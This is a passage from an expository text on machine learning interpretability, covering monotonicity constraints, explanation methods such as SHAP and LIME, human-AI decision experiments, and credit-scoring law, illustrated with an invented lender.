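Suppose the lender's officers say that the risk of default falls the longer someone has been with their employer. The lender looks up 2,000 past borrowers who are alike in every other input.

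| Years with employer | Borrowers | Defaulted | Best prediction | Best prediction under the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 800 | 96 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 to 10 | 800 | 48 | 6% | 10% |
| Over 10 | 400 | 72 | 18% | 10% |

The officers' rule forbids a rise from 6% to 18%, so the model has to pool the last two groups. The Brier score rises by

(800 × 0.04² + 400 × 0.08²) / 2,000 = 0.0019.

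Dropping the input altogether and predicting 10.8% for everyone would raise the score by only 0.0020, so this increase means the constraint has removed about 95% of the input's benefit. Chance can't explain the increase, because the gap between 6% and 18% is almost six times its standard error.

The lender then opens the files of the 400 borrowers in the last row. For 200 of them, the years field contains "99", which staff used to enter for applicants who had no employer. Of these 200, 60 defaulted (30%). Of the other 200, who really had been with an employer for more than ten years, 12 defaulted (6%). Once the lender moves the first 200 into their own category, the remaining default rates are 12%, 6% and 6%, and the constraint has no effect on accuracy.

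If the files had shown that all 400 entries were correct and that most of these borrowers had worked at the factory that closed, the officers' belief would have been false for them. The lender would have had to drop the constraint or add an input for the employer's condition.

If a lender looks for errors only when the data contradict its officers, its corrections will gradually make the data agree with them. It should run the same checks on inputs where the constraint fits well, since a wrong code can also produce the expected pattern.

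### Checking a lesson on new borrowers

If the lender thinks it has learned something from its model, it can retrain the model on many random resamples of the same records and see how often the pattern returns. The dip in its original model depends on only 50 borrowers with heavy debt. In resamples of these 50 people, those with three late payments have a lower default rate than those with two only about three times in four, which is too unstable to count as a discovery. Stability is evidence only for patterns that could have come out differently. The dip never appears in a model with the constraint, but that is because the program prevents it.

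Resampling can't reveal a mistake that runs through all the records, so the lender also needs borrowers from a later period or another region. But under the constraint, the lender now declines everyone with heavy debt and two or three late payments, so it can no longer test its belief about them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 20%, it would need to lend to about 290 people in each group. It could instead study applicants with light debt, who still get loans, but their rates are 15% and 10%, so it would need about 680 people in each group.

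In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) trained neural networks on medical records with mid-range values, searched for rules that reproduced each network's predictions, and tested both the rules and the networks on patients with extreme values. When the training data covered the middle 80% of the range in a breast cancer dataset, the rules were correct for 90.9% of these patients and the network for 75.9%. The rules did better than the network in seven of nine comparisons, which covered three datasets, each divided in three ways.

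The network may contribute little to the rules' accuracy. Rules that the program learned directly from the patients' records scored 89.2% on the same breast cancer test, and on heart disease they sometimes beat the rules taken from the network. Simple rules probably generalized better because they were less able to fit noise.

Kodavanti and colleagues also tried learning the rules from the network's outputs on randomly generated inputs, as someone without the original data would have to. Accuracy on ordinary patients fell in all nine comparisons, once from 89.9% to 82.4%. Many of the random inputs were unlike any real patient. The researchers believe the network was unreliable on those inputs and that the rules reproduced its errors.

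### Predicting from the explanation alone

Kuk, Bobek and Nalepa, in *Comparing explanations from glass-box and black-box machine-learning models*, distinguish two reasons for wanting an explanation. A developer who suspects a fault wants to understand the model, while a doctor or engineer who trusts the model wants to understand what it models. Either can test an explanation by using it to make predictions. If the predictions match the model's outputs, the explanation describes the model, and if they match what later happens to real people, it also describes something about those people.

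Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned this idea into an automatic test. For each input they take a curve from the explanation, read off its height for a new case, and add the heights together:

rebuilt prediction = average prediction + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … ,

where c₁ is the curve for the first input, shifted so that it averages zero. A partial dependence plot already is such a curve. SHAP and LIME give separate attributions for each case, so Selbæk and Hammer sort the cases by the value of the input, divide them into 20 groups and average the attributions in each. Apart from setting the overall average, nothing is fitted to make the result look better.

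We can do this by hand for the lender's original model. If its eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average prediction is 14%. Applicants with two late payments average 22.5%, 8.5 points above that, and applicants with heavy debt average 18.5%, 4.5 points above. Omar's rebuilt risk is 14 + 8.5 + 4.5 = 27%, while the model's actual output is 30%. Ines's is 14 + 1 + 4.5 = 19.5%, while the actual output is 20%. Over all eight kinds, the rebuilt predictions account for 93% of the variation in the model's outputs. The rest is interaction, which separate curves can't express. A loan officer with only the two curves would correctly predict that the model refuses Omar and approves Ines, and so would know about the fault.

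Selbæk and Hammer applied the test to 13 real datasets and four types of black box. On new cases, predictions rebuilt from SHAP accounted for 80% of the variation in the black box's outputs, compared with 70% for partial dependence and 54% for LIME. As a check, they shuffled the heights within each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong values. Every method then did worse than predicting the average, so the test responds to what the explanations contain.

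They ran the same check on existing measures of explanation quality. Two of these, which favor explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, usually rated a damaged explanation above the intact one. A third, called infidelity, handled random noise correctly but usually rated the shuffled version better than the intact one. A lender that uses such a score to choose an explanation method could choose the wrong one.

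The next table shows how well each set of predictions matched real outcomes, for the datasets with a yes-or-no outcome.

| Source of the predictions | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Interpretable additive model, fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model, fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

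Selbæk and Hammer think these results slightly favour keeping the black box and explaining it, since the explanations convey nearly as much as the interpretable model does. For someone who wants to learn from the model, the results can also be read as favouring the interpretable one. A plain linear model reaches 0.883, and the SHAP curves recover only about a third of the black box's advantage over it. The additive model recovers half, and its curves are faithful to the model because they are the model.

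Which method does best depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that partial dependence gives the best possible sum of curves when the inputs are independent, and it slightly outperformed SHAP on synthetic data of that kind. SHAP did best on real data, where inputs are usually related. Selbæk and Hammer left out one real dataset on which partial dependence failed badly for one type of model, because that result would have dominated the averages.

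Kuk and colleagues had earlier run a similar test with if-then rules on six small datasets. A decision tree did better than rules extracted from black boxes on three of them. Rules from the Anchor method were slightly better on two, and clearly better at predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The researchers left every model at its default settings, so tuning might change the order.

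In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, taken from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. On his view, scientists can accept a theory because it fits everything they have observed, without claiming that it is true of what they can't observe. Müller and colleagues likewise require an account of a black box to match the model's output on every recorded case, and its maintainers to revise it whenever a new case contradicts it. A tree that imitates the lender's model 98% of the time would fail until somebody repaired it. Müller and colleagues don't claim that the account reveals the model's hidden reasoning.

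None of these tests removes the circularity. A perfect account of the constrained model would include the rule about late payments and predict every output correctly, but it would not be evidence that the rule is true. The automatic tests also don't show that a person understands the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer point out that an explanation spread over forty inputs could score well and still be useless to a reader.

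### Predicting survival and causing it

Even a pattern that holds up on new data may not help anyone decide what to do. *Prognosis of Gleason score 8 prostatic adenocarcinoma in needle biopsies* also reports that 56% of the men on hormone therapy had died within five years, compared with 7% of those who had their prostate removed. Treatment therefore predicts survival very well, and any model that includes it will probably use it.

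The causes of death suggest that surgery explains only part of the gap of about 50 percentage points in death rates between men who had surgery and men on hormone therapy. Prostate cancer killed 34% of the men on hormone therapy and 3% of those who had surgery, while other causes killed about 22% and 4%. Removing a prostate doesn't protect anyone from heart attacks or strokes, so most of the gap in deaths from other causes must reflect who received each treatment. Surgeons tend to operate on younger, healthier men. This selection must also account for part of the gap in cancer deaths, though we can't tell how much from these figures.

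The distinction matters for constraints, as it did for the blood-pressure drugs. In their survey, Vallon and colleagues asked what effect an increase in each input would have on survival, and a clinician could reasonably answer from knowledge of how cancer spreads. The pattern in the data can differ from that answer, even for tumour stage. Among the high-grade patients studied by Mei and colleagues, men with second-stage and third-stage tumours died at rates 15% and 10% lower than men with first-stage tumours, after adjustment for the other inputs. Nobody thinks that a larger tumour protects a patient, but the adjustment treated surgery and radiotherapy as one category, so the later-stage groups may have included more men who were fit enough for surgery.

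Zhang and colleagues adjusted for surgery and radiotherapy separately and counted only deaths from prostate cancer, in men with cancer of any grade. The death rate was then 21% higher in the third stage than in the first, as clinicians would expect, but still 8% lower in the second. A constraint on stage would make a model's curve agree with the biology in either dataset. It wouldn't correct for the differences between the men who received each treatment, so a doctor still couldn't use the model to predict how long a particular patient would live with surgery instead of hormone therapy.

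## Deciding whether the trade is worth making

A loan officer reads the model's advice and then decides, so the model's accuracy matters only through its effect on the officer's decisions. Suppose the lender's model is right about 90% of applicants. The officer follows it in 85% of the cases where it is right and overrules it in 40% of the cases where it is wrong. Overruling wrong advice gives the right decision when there are only two choices, so the officer is right in

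0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 80.5%

of cases. If a constraint lowers the model's accuracy to 89%, the officer does just as well by following right advice 85.5% of the time. A small gain in credibility could therefore make up for a small loss of accuracy. Only experiments with people can show whether a constraint brings that gain.

### What experts are willing to follow

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, studied rules for spotting early dementia from a patient's age, sex, schooling and answers to two memory tests. Ordinary rule learning produced some strange rules, including one that classed patients as normal if they had more than five years of schooling, didn't know the date and couldn't name a nearby street. The researchers then changed the program so that it could treat a wrong answer only as a sign of impairment. Over 50 random splits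 of the data, accuracy was 90.7% with this constraint and 90.6% without it.

They printed 16 sets of rules of each kind and asked two neurologists how willing they would be, from 0 to 10, to follow each set. With the constraint, the average rose from 3.25 to 5.56 for a neurologist who had worked on the project for about a year, and from 0.25 to 2.38, still close to a refusal, for one who didn't know its aims. Both neurologists' ratings were more closely related to violations of the constraint than to the length of the rules. A follow-up on two medical datasets, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2018), also found that experts were on average more willing to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate.

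The clinicians in the prostate cancer study by Vallon and colleagues showed no such preference, perhaps because a wrong direction is obvious in a written rule but not in a bar chart for one patient. Willingness is also only an opinion, and nobody in these studies screened a patient with the rules, so we don't know whether using them would have helped the neurologists make better diagnoses.

### The most accurate model and the best team

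Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, show why a less accurate model can be the better adviser. In their calculation, a person either accepts the model's answer or works the case out alone. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and working alone costs λ. If the person working alone is right with probability a, accepting the answer pays whenever the model's confidence is at least

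a − λ/(1 + β).

Suppose the officer working alone is always right, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so the threshold is 75%. The lender can choose between two models, each exactly as reliable as its stated confidence. Model A is certain about 50 of every 100 files and 70% confident about the rest, so it gets about 85 right. Model B is certain about 66 files and guesses on the other 34, so it gets about 83 right. With model A, the officer works through 50 files and the team scores 50 + 25 = 75 points. With model B, the officer works through 34 and the team scores 66 + 17 = 83. Model B's extra mistakes don't lower the team's score because they are all on files the officer handles.

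Bansal and colleagues then trained models to maximise the team's expected score and tested them with simulated users on four real datasets, two of them about credit. The expected score usually rose, but the score based on actual right and wrong decisions fell on all four. For a linear model on one credit dataset, it fell from 0.575 to 0.500, which is what a perfect officer would score by ignoring the model. Training seems to have improved the expected score there by producing a model whose predictions were too uncertain to be useful.

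The argument that accuracy isn't everything still holds after this result, but the training method needs improvement. A monotonicity constraint would help such a team if it moved the model's errors into files the officer checks anyway, but monotonicity doesn't ensure this.

### Fraud analysts at work

Two experiments measured how explanations affect professionals doing their own jobs. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three fraud analysts to review real online purchases that a retailer's model was uncertain about. The analysts saw 200 purchases with the transaction data alone, then 200 with the model's risk score as well, and then 300 with each of three kinds of attribution added as an explanation. Their accuracy was 62% with the data alone, 51% with the score, and 57% to 60% with the score and an explanation. The score seemed to mislead the analysts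 and the explanations seemed to partly correct this, although the improvement over the score alone could have been due to chance.

Half of the purchases in that sample were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts, the real fraud rate of 15%, and 500 purchases at each stage. Analysts could also pass a case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers measured success in money, estimating that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300 and refusing a genuine one costs $80. The second column of the table gives the total cost of mistakes as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

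| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Seconds per decision | Sure of their decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 | 12% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 | 24% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 | 33% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 | 36% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. The explanations made them slower and more confident, but had no significant effect on accuracy or the money lost. Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy, confidence and losses, though the differences in accuracy and losses could be due to chance. Accuracy is a poor guide here because an analyst who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time.

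The researchers also tried explanations that listed inputs at random. The analysts' confidence dropped back to about where it was when they saw only the score, so they could tell that something was wrong, but their decisions were about as good as with the real explanations.

The three analysts went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice could account for some of the gain in speed. With 500 purchases in each group, the experiment would probably have missed any change in accuracy smaller than about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large benefit from these explanations but not a modest one.

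### Trust, confidence and better decisions

Newer studies mostly agree that explanations change how people feel more than how well they decide. In a loan-approval task, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation to 4.22 with an interactive one. Higher trust is good only if the model is trustworthy. The officer who trusts the lender's original model, for example, will approve Ines.

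In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the model's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose after the explanation. The researchers had told them that the model was right about 76% of the time, so most would have done better by accepting all its answers.

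Experts have shown a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time, and with the model's prediction they were right 87.7% of the time. Adding a map of the image regions behind the prediction raised this to 88.5%, a gain that could be due to chance. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) gave 16 clinicians an interpretable tool, which raised their confidence but didn't significantly improve their diagnoses. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested a model that draws on medical knowledge, using eight clinicians and the records of 40 patients. The clinicians' decisions improved slightly, but not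 significantly.

Explanations can help by persuading people to follow good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people either followed right advice or overruled wrong advice. Explanations raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, so they hadn't become better at spotting mistakes. This kind of gain depends on the model usually being right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), neutral explanations also led people to follow the model more often but did not significantly affect their accuracy.

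Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe an experiment on matching papers with reviewers in which most participants found the standard explanations helpful but made worse decisions with them. Their decisions improved with a tool designed for the task, which gave them information about the case rather than the model by highlighting passages in the paper that resembled the reviewer's own work.

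All of these experiments varied what people saw, and none compared a constrained model with an unconstrained one. The results still give the lender a reason to prefer a constraint over an explanation when it knows exactly what the fault is. An explanation of Ines's score helps only if the officer notices the problem, which people are evidently bad at, whereas the constrained model's recommendation is to refuse Ines even if the officer notices nothing wrong.

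### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models. A post hoc explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because if it did, the lender could use the explanation instead. Wherever the two differ, the explanation is wrong. A readable model also makes mistakes in the data easier to catch. A loan officer who sees that the third late payment added 8 points to an applicant's risk can check whether that payment was late. Rudin adds that when the inputs are meaningful and well prepared, an interpretable model is often as accurate as a black box.

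Whether that holds depends on the task. A readable model slightly outperformed a random forest on the pneumonia data, but the best readable model in the coupon study was almost ten percentage points behind the best black box. The lender can find out only by building a good interpretable model and testing it.

Language models have made it cheaper to build a decision tree that meets a user's requirements. In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 build trees in small steps. The model could inspect the tree, replace a branch, test the result on data and revise it. Each tree took at most ten minutes and 30 cents to build, and the finished tree made predictions without the language model. A user can state requirements in plain words, such as which way an input should move the prediction or that the tree should rely less on a protected characteristic. The user can also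 explain what an input means when past records lack it.

On 17 small datasets, these trees beat carefully tuned ordinary trees on all but one. On German credit data, however, the AUC was 0.717, compared with 0.700 for the ordinary tree and 0.788 for boosted trees. That is a relative loss of 9%, while Koklev measured an average loss of 0.3% for monotonicity constraints on a dataset of the same name. (The two studies split the data differently, so the comparison is rough.)

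A request in a prompt also isn't a hard constraint, since the language model may misinterpret it or violate it in a later edit. But the finished tree is small enough to check. For late payments, the lender can compare every pair of leaves that two applicants differing only in that input could reach, and reject the tree if the applicant with more late payments ever gets the lower predicted risk.

Rudin says that obeying known structure, such as monotonicity, can help make a model interpretable, so a constrained black box is partly interpretable. It is guaranteed to meet the conditions someone thought to impose, but everything else about it stays hidden. The pneumonia team rejected neural networks because of the faults it hadn't found, which a constraint on asthma would not have fixed. A readable model is therefore the better choice when it is about as accurate as the constrained black box.

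### The case for proven accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors shouldn't demand explanations from models when they have never demanded them of their other tools. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and some treatments with convincing explanations have turned out to be useless or harmful. On this view, a hospital should ask whether careful tests have shown that a model is accurate and reliable for a particular use, and shouldn't choose a less accurate model because its reasoning sounds right.

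The argument also counts against constraints. A constraint forces the model to agree with a plausible theory, and London distrusts such theories. The rule that a higher PSA never improves predicted survival seems safe, but some men with high-grade prostate cancer and a low PSA are in more danger than the rule allows. If a randomised trial showed that patients do better when doctors use the unconstrained model, a hospital would be wrong to impose the rule on it.

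Few models have that kind of evidence. Most have only a good score on past records, which can hide a serious error in a small group or measure the wrong thing. London would presumably also object to using the pneumonia models for admissions, since nobody had tested them for that purpose.

Critics also point out that accuracy helps patients only through how doctors and patients use the predictions, so a more accurate model can do less good if they misread or ignore it. The experiments above don't settle this, because they found little evidence that explanations help people use predictions better.

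A constraint is most valuable where there is the least data for testing the model. If only ten past patients had some combination of symptoms, their records can't show that the model is reliable for the next one, but a hard constraint still holds. The constraint is only as reliable as the belief it is based on, so the hospital should test that belief on the subgroups most likely to be exceptions.

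### Different users and different explanations

Some researchers reject the choice between explanation and accuracy and ask who needs the explanation, and for what. An explanation that suits one person may be useless to another. Omar wants to know what would get him a loan, the officer wants to know whether Omar's file is unusual, and the developer wants to find faults in the model.

*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* reports that physicians unanimously objected to being shown simple rules that approximated a model's advice on ventilator settings. They worried that less experienced colleagues would learn rules that nobody had validated, and one called the result "false security". A developer might have found the same rules a useful summary. Experience also mattered in the study of 16 clinicians, where senior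 doctors checked the tool's output much more actively than junior ones.

A lender could misuse this argument to show each audience whatever reassures it. The explanations may differ in form and detail, but each has to be true of the same model. A constraint helps because everyone can rely on the direction in which late payments count. That may be most of what an applicant needs to hear, but it is almost no use to a developer looking for unknown faults, because it concerns a fault that can no longer occur.

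### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks that the recommendation is part of the problem. Once people have seen an answer, they tend to fixate on it, and an explanation that only justifies it makes this worse. He proposes tools that give no recommendation and instead present evidence for and against each option the person wants to consider. A loan officer might ask about lending Omar the full amount, lending him half, or refusing, and see what in his record counts for and against each. Miller argues that this is closer to how experts think, since they start with a few likely options and look for evidence that would rule some out.

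Miller's paper is a proposal, and the most similar experiments he cites are only mildly encouraging. When people had to commit to a decision before seeing the model's advice, they followed wrong advice slightly less often, but their overall performance didn't improve significantly, and they disliked the procedure. Miller recommends his approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider. It would be slow for a lender with thousands of small applications a day. In the fraud experiment, where speed mattered, the score alone worked well.

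A tool of this kind still needs a model to determine which facts count for an option and which count against it, and a constraint helps with this. If the officer compares Ines with Omar using the lender's original model, the third late payment appears as evidence for lending to her. With a monotone model and the baseline Shapley attribution described earlier, an extra late payment can't appear as evidence for lending. But if the experts are wrong about the direction of an effect, the tool will put genuine evidence on the wrong side or leave it out.

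### What the law requires

American credit law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, but doesn't require them to use a readable model. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered. The commentary accepts more than one method of identifying them from a score, and doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

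A constraint doesn't produce these reasons, so a lender with a monotone black box still needs an attribution method. But the constraint keeps the reasons from being perverse. Under the original model, the lender could truthfully tell Omar that it refused him partly because of his late payments, even though one more late payment would have got him the loan.

One part of Regulation B is itself close to a constraint. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, but it may not treat applicants aged 62 or over less favourably than the younger age group it favours most. Written for the predicted risk f, with the other inputs x fixed, a sufficient condition is

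f(x, older age) ≤ f(x, younger age) for every older age from 62 and every younger age below 62.

A lender can enforce this by giving the model one input that records whether the applicant is 62 or over, leaving out all other information about age, and requiring that being 62 or over never raises the predicted risk.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In February 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have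 changed the result could be enough. A monotone model gives more sensible explanations of this kind. A lender that kept a faulty model and filtered the fault out of its explanations would struggle to argue that it had described the principles it actually applied.

The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies AI systems used for credit scoring of individuals or for decisions about essential public benefits as high-risk. It also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in such decisions. The requirements for these systems are still being phased in, so a lender has to check which ones apply when it deploys a model.

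Some public bodies have to give more detail. Since 2017, French agencies have had to tell people, on request, how far an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, which data it used, and what weight each factor had in their case. Since April 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to give a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision was made, with more detail for decisions that have a greater impact. A points system or a short tree provides this information directly. An agency using a constrained black box would have to estimate the weights with an attribution method and defend its choice of method, so the interpretable model is usually better for public decisions.

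### Choosing among the four options

The lender can keep an unconstrained black box with explanations, constrain the black box, put readable rules in front of it, or replace it with an interpretable model. The order of the steps matters because early steps can make later ones unnecessary.

1. Check that the model predicts what the decision depends on. If it doesn't, find better data before comparing models.
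2. List the conditions that must never fail, and the reasons the law entitles people to. If the list contains a condition on the model's behaviour, an unconstrained black box is acceptable only if a formal check shows that it already complies.
3. Set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, then build the best interpretable model that meets the conditions. If its loss is clearly within the limit, use it.
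4. If the loss is too large and retraining is possible, constrain the black box. Test each condition on the groups for which it is most likely to be false.
5. If retraining is impossible, put rules in front of the black box, and measure separately how many approvals and refusals they explain.
6. Have staff decide real past cases alone, with the prediction, and with the prediction and an explanation. Compare the cost of their mistakes, and show the explanation to staff only if it lowers that cost.

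The last step requires more cases than most studies have used. The lender would need about 2,600 files in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 83% correct decisions.

The target is reasonable for the invented lender, which wants to know who will default on a loan. The lender insists on the late-payment condition and must give refused applicants reasons. Its unconstrained model has an AUC of 0.800, and it will accept losing up to 2% of that. An additive model with monotone curves has an AUC of 0.781, a loss of 2.4% (interval 1.8% to 3.0%). At the lender's usual approval rate, this model makes about 62 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants than the unconstrained one. The constrained black box makes about 26 more and stays within the 2% limit.

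The lender therefore uses the constrained black box. It refuses Omar and Ines, and tells Omar that the main reasons are his late payments, which account for 15 percentage points of his 28% risk, and his debt, which accounts for 9. If the additive model had scored 0.792, the lender should have used that instead. If the lender had bought a model it couldn't retrain, it would have needed a rule for applicants with heavy debt and three late payments.

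A hospital deciding which pneumonia patients can safely go home has to stop at the first step, because its records cover only outcomes under usual care. It should start collecting evidence on outcomes under each kind of care, from a trial if one is ethical.

Until the hospital has that evidence, it can use a model to help doctors but not to send anyone home automatically. The readable model was at least as accurate as the random forest, so the hospital has no reason to accept a black box, constrained or not. It should correct the readable model's asthma term and have a doctor review every patient with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, whatever the model predicts. Doctors have to weigh each admission anyway, so the hospital could also try Miller's approach and show them the evidence for and against sending the patient home before showing them a score.
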